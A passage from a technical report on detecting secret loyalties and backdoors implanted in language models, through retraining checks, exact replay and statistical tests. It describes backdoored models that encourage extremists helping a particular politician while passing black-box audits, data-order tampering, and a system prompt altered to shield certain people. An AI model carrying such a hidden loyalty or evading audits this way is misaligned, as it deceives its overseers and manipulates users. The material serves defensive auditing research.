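In an example from Jia and colleagues, the run has 90,000 steps, divided into 45 stretches of 2,000. If the customer repeats nine stretches at three providers, two providers do 18,000 extra steps each, adding 36,000 steps, or 40% of the original run. The repeated stretches cover 18,000 of the 90,000 steps, so tampering confined to a single step has a 20% chance of falling inside one, and the distance test still has to detect it.

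The researchers regard a single tampered step as the worst case, because networks tend to forget a backdoor that later training doesn't reinforce. If the attacker had to tamper in five of the 45 stretches, the customer would have about a 69% chance of repeating at least one of those five.

The extra 40% of computation isn't enough to reach 99.6% accuracy, because three providers return three models, which give only three distances, too few to reveal a cluster. Jia and colleagues got around this by sending the same job to each provider five times. For the nine stretches, that means 14 extra copies of 18,000 steps, or 280% of the original run's computation. With 16 providers, as in the main experiments, the extra computation is 300%, enough for three complete reproductions with new seeds. Their statistical test exceeded 95% accuracy only with at least six honest providers. A different outlier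 rule worked with five providers in total, but they chose its threshold to fit their own results and don't claim it would work elsewhere.

For language models, these additions require a lot of computing. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, each of Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter pretraining runs took about 15,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100s. Adding 40% would take about 6,000 more hours, and adding 300% about 45,000.

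### From cloud providers to a language model company

In Jia and colleagues' method, the customer doesn't know which providers are honest, so the researchers assume that malicious providers don't collude and that each uses a different backdoor. Otherwise, the malicious models could form a tight cluster of their own. In one test, the method still worked when five of the 15 returned models contained the same backdoor, because honest models were in the majority. The researchers expect many errors if there are at least as many colluding providers as honest ones.

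A team checking a language model can avoid this problem by running all the repeats itself. It then knows which models are honest and can test directly whether the company's checkpoint lies within their spread. It can also use a new data order in each repeat. Jia and colleagues expect a malicious ordering of clean data to produce an unusual result compared with random orderings, though they didn't test this.

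But the team needs genuine checkpoints. The cloud customer downloads them during training, and the providers don't know which stretches of training the customer will repeat. A team that arrives after training depends on the company's records, so the company should publish a digital fingerprint of every checkpoint before the team chooses which stretches to repeat.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a way to check such records. The company supplies a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and regular checkpoints. Models briefly perform especially well on examples they were just trained on, so an auditor can test whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly produced it, then retrain only the suspicious stretches. Testing a sample of the data takes about 1.3% of the computing used in the original training.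 The protocol also calculates the seed from the dataset, which limits the trainers' freedom to choose a convenient data order. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet detect small additions of data, including ones that insert a backdoor, and doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

The distance measure is another obstacle. Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues knew of no equivalent for models that generate text. In their one language experiment, they fine-tuned BERT to sort news articles by topic. The method classified all five providers correctly, but sorting articles into a few categories is much simpler than conversation. KL divergence between next-token probabilities is an obvious candidate for modern language models, but someone would still have to show that it separates honest from tampered stretches, especially when the tampering affects only conversations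 about one person.

Any tolerance for honest variation also leaves some room for deliberate changes, which is a strong reason to remove the variation altogether if possible.

### Controlling the rounding

The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* argues that nobody can validate a model's documented origin by retraining it, because training is non-deterministic and expensive. Researchers have since shown that the non-determinism is avoidable, at least for small models. If two parties can make their calculations match exactly, an auditor can repeat a training step and expect the same weights, bit for bit.

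A computer's "deterministic mode" makes one machine give the same result every time, but another type of processor may still round differently. Srivastava and colleagues solved this by having both parties calculate with extra digits, round after every layer of the network, and agree on how to round. The processors' results normally differ only in the extra digits, so rounding removes the difference.

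Occasionally, the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose the parties round to whole numbers. The trainer's processor calculates 2.4999 and rounds it to 2, while the auditor's calculates 2.5001 and would round it to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records "down" in a log, and the auditor follows the log and also gets 2.

But the auditor can't copy every rounding direction. If the trainer computes 2.0001 and the auditor computes 1.9999, both round to 2, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. Copying "down" would give the auditor 1. The trainer therefore records a direction only when the value is far enough from the rounded result, and otherwise tells the auditor to ignore the log for that value.

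Both parties also store fingerprints of their checkpoints in a tree, where each fingerprint covers the two below it and the top one covers the entire run. If the top fingerprints match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the parties work down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A third party can then decide who is right by rerunning only the short interval of training that ends at that checkpoint.

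Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 23 million parameters, which they trained from scratch, and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor got identical weights with every pairing of three types of Nvidia processor. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as training without rounding and logging, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

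Storage is a bigger problem. After compression, the log for the image classifier took at least 91 megabytes per step. At that rate, 100 passes through its 50,000 training images, in batches of 64, would produce about 7 terabytes. Almost all of this is unnecessary, since the auditor needed to correct at most about one in ten million logged values. But nobody can yet predict which ones. Rounding more coarsely eliminated the need for corrections in these tests, but it slowed training. The method also requires a company to trust the auditor with its data and model, and the researchers hadn't adapted it to training spread across many processors, which every large language model requires.

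### Exact replay of a whole language model

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) adapted exact replay to a cluster of processors. They pretrained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps on a single ordinary computer, including one with an Apple or standard PC processor, and check that the result exactly matches the published fingerprint.

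To make this possible, they had to control far more than the order of addition:

- Some processors multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round twice.
- Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's keep them.
- The same seed produces different random numbers on different hardware.
- Ordinary software changes the order of the data when the number of processors changes.
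- The processors in a cluster have to combine their results in a fixed order.

Donaghy and colleagues' model trained about five times more slowly on 48 processors than an optimised conventional version would have. Even that speed required 8-bit arithmetic, because their 16-bit software was slower. Partly because of the slowdown, they trained the model on only a tenth as much text as a comparable open model used, and it scored lower on standard tests.

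Their work also illustrates the main objection to exact replay, which is that every part of the software stack must be reproducible. One uncontrolled operation in the mathematical libraries, the communication between processors or the data pipeline can make the results diverge. Some of this software comes from outside vendors who may not publish the code, and an update to any part can break the match. A company must then either freeze its software for the entire run or retest everything after each change. In a small example, Srivastava and colleagues found that a standard random number function gave identical results on five types of processor for lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but one processor differed when the list reached 40,961.

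Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model generates much of its own training material, so text generation must be exactly repeatable too. *Reproducibility*, a user guide for the popular text-generation program vLLM, instructs users to uninstall one library and fix several settings to repeat such a run. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early method for repeatable generation reduced speed by about 61.5%, and a later version reduced it by about 34%. The paper describes exact reproducibility of large models as a "tractable engineering problem".

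Some developers already have their own reasons to make training deterministic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes deterministic software for pretraining, post-training and text generation with "minimal performance overhead". The developers wanted it for debugging and stable training. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, in *OpGuard*, compare large-scale training runs bit by bit to locate faults. These goals don't require results to match across different makes of processor, which probably explains much of the difference in overhead from OPEN-1B. An auditor with the same type of hardware as the company might therefore avoid most of the fivefold slowdown.

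### Spot checks with exact replay

Deterministic training, which Banerjee and Aarne want researchers to develop, would let an auditor spot-check a run without estimating how much results vary between runs. The auditor would repeat randomly chosen steps and compare fingerprints. A single mismatch would show that something had departed from the record, although a hardware fault could also cause one.

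If the trainers had tampered with 1% of the steps, checking 300 random steps would find at least one tampered step about 95% of the time, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. Tampering in one of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps would escape the same check more than 99% of the time. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many independent auditors share the work until they have checked every step. Their system covers only pretraining, so it would not reveal a loyalty that someone added later.

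The auditors of OPEN-1B use the same proprietary library that trained it, so any malicious code in that library could affect the original and the reproduction equally. Because there is only one correct output, someone could write a second library from scratch and compare the outputs of the two, as Wheeler's method does with compilers.

### Matching the design to the suspicion

The best design depends on the check. For a model already in use, exact replay is possible only if the original trainers controlled the arithmetic and kept the necessary records. If exact replay is impossible and the trainers saved no checkpoints, the team has to repeat the whole run and accept the full spread of results between runs.

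More complete records make it possible to combine designs. Repeating post-training from the company's base model is a sensitive test of that stage, while repeating stretches of pretraining tests whether the base model came from the documented data. Having an outsider supply the seed before training would reduce the risk from a malicious data order, which exact replay can't detect. A company that wants to make these cheaper checks possible has to save its checkpoints, fingerprints and data order during training, because it may not be able to reconstruct them afterwards.

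## How large an implanted loyalty is beside ordinary differences

How far a loyalty shifts the deployed model's answers depends on how strongly it affects an answer and on how many of the tester's prompts activate it:

average effect = share of prompts that activate the loyalty × effect on those prompts

Suppose a loyalty makes answers that help its principal 70 percentage points more common, but only one prompt in a thousand activates it, so the average rises by just 0.07 points. A loyalty that adds only 3 points, but on every prompt, has an average effect more than 40 times larger. On randomly chosen prompts, neither would stand out against variation similar to the standard error of 3.44 points in the refusal experiments. Better-chosen prompts would expose the 70-point loyalty but would do little to reveal the 3-point one, because every prompt already activates it.

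| Kind of loyalty | On ordinary prompts | On activating prompts | What limits detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but rarely active | Far smaller than the run-to-run spread | Probably far larger than the spread | Finding the activating prompts |
| Weak but always active | Similar to the spread or smaller | The same, since every relevant prompt activates it | The run-to-run spread |
| Strong and always active | Much larger than the spread | The same | Neither |

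### A strong loyalty that rarely activates

The best measurements come from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, in which Lamerton and Roger built models loyal to a particular politician. When a user shows extremist intentions that would benefit this politician, the model encourages the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaves like a normal assistant. The researchers tested each model on conversations unlike its training conversations, and counted a conversation as loyal if the model gave this encouragement in any answer.

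| Model size (parameters) | Loyal conversations, all conditions met | Same politician, no extremist intentions | Extremist intentions, another politician | KL divergence from the untampered model on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% | 0.0019 nats per token |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.0043 nats per token |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0.0040 nats per token |

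The divergences in the last column are much smaller than those between honest runs. Kishino and colleagues report a KL divergence between pretraining seeds of about 0.1 bits per byte, or 0.07 nats per byte. At four bytes per token, which is typical for English, that is roughly 0.28 nats per token, or 65 to 150 times the divergence that the loyalty caused.

This calculation combines results from different models and texts, so only its order of magnitude means much. Kishino and colleagues' figure comes from small base models and whole passages, whereas Lamerton and Roger compared assistants token by token on chat. But Fehlauer and colleagues, also working token by token, found a divergence of about 0.41 between seeds for typical tokens. They don't state the unit, but the figure is close to 0.28 whether it is in bits or nats.

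Whether a tester would notice the loyalty depends not only on the ratio but also on how much the divergence between honest runs varies from pair to pair. A deployed model at 0.284 nats would be suspicious if every honest pair were exactly 0.28 nats apart, but among Kishino and colleagues' seven runs the divergence had a standard deviation of 0.0071 bits per byte, or about 0.02 nats per token. Their method treats divergence as a squared distance, so a loyalty whose effects are unrelated to those of the seed adds its own divergence to the total. The loyalty would therefore move the deployed model by only a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation. Three other loyal models that Lamerton and Roger built had divergences of 0.021 to 0.024 nats, which would move it by about one standard deviation.

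Testing on more ordinary chat would not help, because the differences between seeds are real and do not average out. Reusing the company's base model might help, but nobody appears to have published the KL divergence between post-training runs that differ only in their seed. It is therefore unclear whether a difference of 0.004 nats would stand out in that comparison.

### What changes on activating prompts

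The loyalty should be much easier to see in conversations that meet the activation condition. Lamerton and Roger don't report how often the untampered models gave loyal-looking answers in the same test conversations. But the loyal models almost never encouraged extremists who supported another politician. If an untampered model is that cautious with everyone, the loyalty raises the rate of encouragement by almost 70 percentage points.

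Changing the seed is unlikely to have such a large effect. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang and colleagues took the tenth of harmful prompts on which a model complied most often. On those prompts, a model from another pretraining run with the same recipe complied 93% as often, on average. A rise of 70 points would also be about 20 times the standard error in that study. One important difference is that Lamerton and Roger's conversations contain several answers, which gives an honest model more chances to slip. Still, the gap is large enough that a few dozen suitable conversations could reveal it.

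The tester would have to score what the answers recommend, because KL divergence can hide even a change this large. At 0.28 nats per token, two honest models accumulate a divergence of 56 nats over a 200-token answer, much of it probably from harmless differences in wording. Suppose a loyalty raises the chance of a harmful recommendation from 1% to 70%. Measured only on whether the answer contains such a recommendation, the divergence is

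0.7 × ln(0.70/0.01) + 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.99) ≈ 2.6 nats.

The loyal model's wording would also change, so its total divergence would be higher than this. But a judge who records only whether each answer helps the principal ignores most of the irrelevant variation, which makes the change from 1% to 70% obvious.

### How hard the activating prompts are to find

To find out how much an auditor needs to know, Lamerton and Roger tried five questioning techniques at five levels of knowledge. The techniques included direct questions about hidden loyalties and "prefilling", in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level, or 150 in all. The table shows the share of answers that revealed the loyalty, after the researchers removed false alarms by hand.

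| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the condition and the principal | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The principal's name was more useful than the activation condition, which is encouraging for a tester who can list plausible principals. In January 2026, Forethought's research agenda guessed that audits of this kind "could probably catch a secret loyalty" in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that this was too optimistic for narrow loyalties.

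They also used Petri, a program in which one AI model holds long conversations with another to draw out bad behaviour. When they gave Petri both the condition and the principal, the three loyal models showed the behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of 20 conversations. These rates are lower than the 70% in the main test, so even an auditor who knows the condition may not write prompts that reliably activate the loyalty.

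But the untampered 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with Petri, compared with 40% for its loyal counterpart. Small models often help with dangerous requests, so this one probably helped extremists because it was bad at refusing them, whichever politician they supported. A tester who only counted loyal-looking answers would have suspected the wrong model, although the difference is uncertain with only 20 conversations per model.

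Lamerton and Roger suggest systematically auditing the model for every combination of a plausible principal and a plausible condition. With 100 principals, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 100,000 conversations per model. They consider even a moderately broad search prohibitively expensive. A team that can afford to pretrain a large model again may find the cost acceptable. The bigger problem is that the list of conditions will never be complete.

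A retraining check makes the search somewhat easier. The team can give a broad set of prompts to the deployed model and the reproductions, look for topics on which the deployed model differs from the reproductions, and write more prompts on those topics. This works only if some of the original prompts are close enough to the condition that activates the loyalty to affect the deployed model's answers. If one ordinary conversation in 10,000 activates a loyalty that then appears 70% of the time, a tester needs about 43,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

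### A weak loyalty that is always active

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, measured a weak, persistent preference among commercial models for the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and scored how favourable each answer was. They estimated whether each company's models were more favourable to their own company than to the others. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means a model is always entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the rest.

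Finke and Casper found strong evidence of favouritism in the models of xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI (p < 0.00001), and none in those of Alibaba, Meta and Google. The estimate for xAI's models was 0.15. They don't claim that anyone implanted the favouritism, and consider both accidental effects of training and deliberate choices as possible causes. They note that ordinary conversations would not reveal the effect, because detecting it takes a fairly large statistical test.

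The experiment shows that researchers can detect a small preference in existing models by using many prompts. A retraining check has the harder task of determining whether the preference is larger than honest runs of the recipe would produce. More prompts give a more precise estimate of the deployed model's preference, but they don't measure how much that preference would vary with the seed. Finke and Casper did not measure this variation because they had no retrained copies of the models.

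Nobody appears to have published the measurement a tester would want, which is how much a language model's treatment of named politicians or companies varies between pretraining runs of one recipe. The closest evidence comes from post-training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey answers typical of particular groups. For political parties, they used 200 questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers. Their score is

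agreement = answers matching the Democratic majority / answers matching either majority,

so 0.5 means that the model sides with the two parties equally often. When they repeated post-training with three seeds, the score typically had a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.076. Suppose the reproductions score 0.50 on average and the deployed model scores 0.55. This difference is more than four standard deviations at the low end of the range, but less than one at the high end.

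Even the upper figure may understate how much a full retraining would vary. The base models were the same each time, and post-training taught political answers directly, whereas a normal recipe leaves most opinions about politicians undetermined. BERT's gender associations, which nobody trained deliberately, varied much more with the pretraining seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports similar variation in cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). When models were fine-tuned on the same instructions with three seeds, some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

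Two findings are more encouraging for the tester. Liu and colleagues found that, on questions the training covered, post-trained models favoured the more common side more strongly than their training examples did. A slight undocumented bias in the data could therefore produce a larger and more visible preference. According to *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of how models treat countries, such favouritism originates in post-training. If the suspected loyalty is weak and of this type, reusing the company's base model is likely to help more than adding prompts.

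### A strong loyalty that is always active

A strong, constant preference is easy to detect, as some of Liu and colleagues' models show. A model trained on equal numbers of Democratic and Republican answers had an agreement score of 0.51 on questions that the training covered, while one trained only on Democratic answers scored 0.98. The gap of 0.47 is 6 to 39 times the typical standard deviation between post-training seeds. Almost any set of political questions would reveal it, with no need to find special prompts.

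An attacker who wanted to keep a loyalty secret would avoid making it this obvious, because users and journalists could notice it without a retrained copy. Retraining the model would still help establish whether the documented recipe explains the behaviour.

The cause may also lie outside the weights. Finke and Casper cite a case in which xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to the system prompt of Grok, the company's model. A system prompt is the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and the changed prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. If a team gives the same altered prompt to the deployed model and the reproductions, all of them may show the bias, and the team will not detect it by comparing them. The team should therefore compare the weights under identical instructions and separately check the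 instructions that the company uses.

### Comparing names as well as models

A tester can remove some of the variation between runs by asking each question several times with different names. One version might ask whether a certain politician's tax plan is sensible, and the others would attribute the same plan to comparable politicians. The tester then calculates how much better each model treats the suspected principal than the others, and compares the two results:

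contrast = (deployed model's score for the principal − its average score for the other names) − (reproduction's score for the principal − its average score for the other names)

Here is an invented example, in which the scores are the percentage of favourable answers:

| | Suspected principal | Comparable politicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 71 | 58 | 13 |
| Reproduction | 61 | 52 | 9 |
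| Contrast | | | 4 |

The deployed model is 10 points more favourable to the principal than the reproduction is, but it is also 6 points more favourable to the other politicians, so most of that gap reflects a generally more positive model. The deployed model favours the principal over the other politicians by 13 points. The reproduction also favours the principal, by 9 points, perhaps because the training data contain more praise for this politician. Subtracting the reproduction's 9 points from the deployed model's 13 removes both effects and leaves 4 points.

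The contrast therefore cancels any seed effect that changes a model's answers equally for all the names, such as a tendency to flatter, refuse or agree with the user. It also cancels the documented data's effects on models' answers about each person, because the reproduction was trained on the same data. It does not cancel a run's chance preference for one name, so the remaining 4 points in the example could reflect either a loyalty or such a preference.

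Using more names helps only up to a point. Suppose that each run's chance preferences are independent, with standard deviation σ for every name. With *k* comparison names and *r* reproductions, they give the contrast a standard deviation of

σ × √[(1 + 1/*k*)(1 + 1/*r*)].

With one comparison name and one reproduction, this is 2σ. Ten comparison names reduce it to about 1.5σ. It can never fall below σ, because the deployed model's chance preference for the principal always remains. The team can estimate how large such preferences are by recalculating the contrast with each of the other names in the principal's place.

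The subtraction also assumes that a model's general tendencies add the same number of points for every name. If one model exaggerates all its opinions, a 9-point advantage might become 18 points without any loyalty. Scores near 0% or 100% leave little room for differences, so a model that refuses every political question would show no contrast even if it were loyal.

Nobody appears to have used the full two-model contrast to look for a loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger tried the name swap on their loyal 7-billion-parameter model. They told the auditors the activation condition and had them test for loyalty to the real principal or to one of four other politicians. Using the five questioning techniques, the auditors detected a loyalty to the real principal in 18% of 50 answers, and to the others in 4% to 8%. The confidence intervals overlap, although the real principal also stood out on three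 of Petri's four scores. When the auditors did not know the condition, Petri's scores showed no clear difference.

The swap would be especially useful for the untampered model that gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time. If that model was just bad at refusing, it should help supporters of other politicians about as often, and most of the apparent loyalty would disappear. Lamerton and Roger did not report that test.

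### Which names to compare

The names used for comparison should resemble the principal, or the models may treat them differently for reasons unrelated to a loyalty. They should also be about as common as the principal's name, because training runs without an implanted loyalty differ most on rare tokens. A famous president is therefore a poor comparison for an obscure regional politician, whose treatment is likely to vary more from run to run.

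Some kinds of principal are easier to match with a control than others. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have similar biases towards countries with similar economies in the same region. Biases towards companies depended partly on industry and region. For politicians, the researchers found no grouping by ideology and suspected that the biases were idiosyncratic or depended on features of the name itself. One carefully chosen politician may therefore be a poor control, so a tester should use many.

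The people named for comparison can also be too similar to the principal. In a less precise loyal model that Lamerton and Roger built, the behaviour appeared in 77% of activating conversations about the principal, but it also spread to some other politicians with similar political characteristics. It appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in 0 of 11 about another, less similar politician. Using only the first as a comparison would give a gap of 24 percentage points, while using only the second would give 77. The samples are small and the automated judge exaggerated some of these rates, but the difference is a good reason to include both close and distant comparisons.

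The same model gave loyal answers in 39% of conversations with extremists who opposed the principal. It had apparently learned to respond to extreme content about this politician, whether or not the politician would benefit. Testers should therefore also include users with the opposite aim, because favourable and hostile behaviour could cancel out in an average.

### Choosing the prompts

The prompts should give a loyal model a realistic opportunity to help its principal. The activation condition Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's test. A bare question about the principal might not meet such a condition, so the team should include long conversations and everyday tasks, such as summarising news about the principal or advising a supporter.

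*Clash of Languages* (2026) compared the political positions of 11 models in 16 languages and found that the language of the prompt affected those positions about three times as much as the choice of model. The effect of language was similar across models, so much of it should cancel if the deployed model and the reproductions receive identical prompts. But the effect also depended on the topic, so a tester cannot measure it on one topic and subtract it from the results on others.

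Testing only in English could miss a loyalty. *It's the humans, not the data* tested 14 models in English, French and Chinese. Only one assistant, from the French company Mistral, favoured France, and it did so only when the prompt was in French. A team that suspects loyalty to a government should include prompts in that country's language.

Reasoning before answering can also hide a preference. Liu and colleagues' models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data less when they reasoned first, although the imbalance still influenced them. A tester should therefore ask for some immediate answers. Pushing back may also help. When a prompt claimed that most people or most researchers gave a certain answer, the models with no party preference changed 21% of their answers, while models that had been consistently Republican throughout post-training changed almost none. Unusual resistance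 on questions about one principal could thus be a sign of loyalty, though these experiments used only multiple-choice questions.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that training runs agreed closely on tokens that the trained model predicted with near certainty, but that among other tokens, agreement depended little on predictability. Honest runs should therefore differ little on questions with a clear factual answer, such as whether a court convicted the principal, which makes these questions a sensitive test for a loyalty that distorts facts. But a loyal model may state facts accurately and favour the principal only on matters of judgement, where honest runs differ more, so the team needs both kinds of prompt.

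## How many reruns the test needs and where to set the threshold

A deployed model will almost always differ somewhat from its reproductions, so a team comparing them needs a threshold for deciding whether an honest run could have produced a gap of that size. The threshold the team can set depends mainly on the number of reproductions. With only two or three, it can detect only loyalties that cause a very large gap.

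### Why testing for identical models fails

The standard way to compare two sets of data is a two-sample test, which asks whether both sets come from the same probability distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test for language models. Many people use Meta's Llama models through another company's servers, and that company may have compressed the model to save money without telling anyone. The test compares the company's answers with answers from the weights that Meta published:

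1. Give both models the same prompts and collect several answers to each.
2. Measure how similar two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Add the average similarity among the first model's answers to the average among the second's, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two models' answers. The result should be close to zero if the models are identical.
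4. Shuffle the answers between the two models at random and repeat the calculation many times. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected compression or watermarking 77% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning on a single pass through 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. The researchers audited 31 commercial services, and 11 failed.

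The test suits that purpose because the company claims to run exactly the weights that Meta published. But an honest reproduction gives somewhat different answers, so the hypothesis that the two models are identical is false. Gao and colleagues note that some versions of their test will detect any difference, given enough answers. A team that uses one of these versions and collects enough answers will therefore reject every honest reproduction too.

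Even copies with identical weights can fail the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large differences between copies of the same model, including one from a reputable provider, and attributes them to differences in the software that runs the copies. *DiFR* (2025) describes a newer method that ranks one answer from the suspect model against about 100 from a trusted copy. This method also tests whether the distributions are the same.

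Adding more reference models doesn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues accepted two versions of Llama as legitimate, one at full numerical precision and one at half, and failed a service only if it differed from both. A team could do the same with ten reproductions, but an eleventh honest run would differ from all ten and fail the test.

A better approach allows some difference between the models. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score each answer for a behaviour such as toxicity and test whether the two models' scores differ by more than a tolerance ε. In their test, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on how the models' next scores will differ. A fee cancels any expected profit from differences up to ε. If the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units, the team concludes that the difference exceeds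 ε, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The team can check the total after every batch of answers and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance, ε. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on five groups of unrelated tasks. When they set ε to the small difference produced by a change in sampling settings, the test flagged all five models. Detection fell as they raised ε. For a retraining check, the natural choice of ε is the difference between honest runs, so the team still needs several reproductions to set it. The researchers also warn that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors.

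### Why more answers don't help

A model's measured score reflects both sampling noise and the run-to-run spread. If the score is the percentage of answers that show some behaviour, then roughly

variance of the measured score = σ² + p(1 − p)/m,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, *p* is the rate of the behaviour and *m* is the number of answers. Only the last term, the sampling noise, shrinks as *m* grows.

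Suppose the behaviour appears in half of all answers and σ is 3.44 percentage points, the standard error of a single model's average in the refusal experiments. The table shows how often a team with one reproduction would wrongly flag an honest deployed model if it used an ordinary two-sample test that allows only for sampling noise.

| Answers from each model | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11% |
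| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% |

The test should give 5% in every row. Collecting more answers pushes the figure above that, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the harmless difference between the two runs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos made a version of this mistake before they repeated their Greek fine-tuning run with new seeds. Their 1,000-question test had a sampling error of about ±3.4 points, but three runs that differed only in seed spanned 7.7 points. Every effect of data or training method they had been interpreting was smaller than that spread. The repeated runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

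### Ranking the deployed model among the reproductions

The simplest valid test puts all the models in order. If the deployed model is an honest run of the recipe, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With *n* reproductions there are *n* + 1 models, so an honest deployed model has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of having the highest score. More generally,

p-value = (1 + number of reproductions that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

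*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies this formula as a general way to detect outliers. If two of 19 reproductions score at least as high as the deployed model, the p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. If none does, it is 1/20, or 0.05, so 19 is the smallest number of reproductions that can reach the usual 5% level. With ten reproductions, the p-value can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, however high the deployed model scores.

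These figures are for a one-sided test, in which the team decides beforehand that only unusually favourable treatment of the principal counts. If unusually hostile treatment also counts, the team needs 39 reproductions.

The rank test makes no assumption about the shape of the spread, so it remains valid when honest runs fall into separate clusters. But it assumes that the deployed model is a typical run. If the company trained several models and released the one that testers liked best, the deployed model is not a random draw, and the team would have to select its reproductions in the same way.

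Bates and colleagues point out that the 5% rate holds only on average over all the sets of reproductions a team might have trained. Some sets happen to contain no high-scoring run, which makes the threshold too low. With 19 reproductions, about one set in seven gives a real false-alarm rate above 10%. If the threshold is too low, a regulator who checks many deployed models against the same 19 reproductions would repeat the error in every check.

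The ranking also doesn't measure distance. A deployed model that scores one point above the highest reproduction gets the same p-value, 0.05, as one that scores 50 points above it.

### A threshold based on the spread

If scores from honest runs roughly follow a bell curve, a team can manage with fewer reproductions by measuring how far the deployed model lies from their average. It should flag the model if

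|deployed score − average of the reproductions| > *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*).

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the *n* reproductions' scores. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for random variation in the deployed model's own run, and 1/*n* accounts for error in the reproductions' average. The factor *t* is the value that leaves a total of 5% in the two tails of Student's t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger for small *n* because a few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

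The table applies the formula to a spread of 3.44 points. The last column shows how large the loyalty's effect must be for the team to have a 90% chance of detecting it if the true spread is also 3.44 points.

| Reproductions | Multiplier of *s* | Threshold (points) | Effect detected 90% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | 53.5 | 88 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 17.1 | 27 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 17 |
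| 10 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 13 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 12 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 6.7 | 11 |

Going from 3 reproductions to 10 halves the threshold, but going from 10 to 25 lowers it by only one point. Beyond about 10, the main obstacle is that there is only one deployed model, and no number of reproductions can show how lucky or unlucky its training run was.

On this scale, three reproductions would be enough to detect a loyalty that adds 70 points on the prompts that activate it. If a loyalty adds only 3 points, the test would flag the model just 14% of the time even with unlimited reproductions, compared with 5% for an honest model. Both estimates assume that honest runs vary by 3.44 points on those prompts, which the team would have to check.

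Researchers who compare two training methods can repeat both and average the results, whereas a retraining check has only one deployed model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with a spread of 4.4 points, about 11 runs of each method would detect a difference of 6.3 points 90% of the time, and about 40 runs of each would detect a difference of 3.2 points.

A common mistake is to leave out the 1 under the square root, which turns the formula into a confidence interval for the recipe's average. With 25 reproductions, more than two-thirds of honest models would fall outside that interval.

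A single reproduction gives no estimate of *s*, because the formula divides by *n* − 1, which is zero. The rank test also cannot give a p-value below 0.5. If the deployed model is eight points more favourable to a politician than the one reproduction, those two numbers don't show whether honest runs typically differ by one point or by 20.

### When a few runs give a misleading spread

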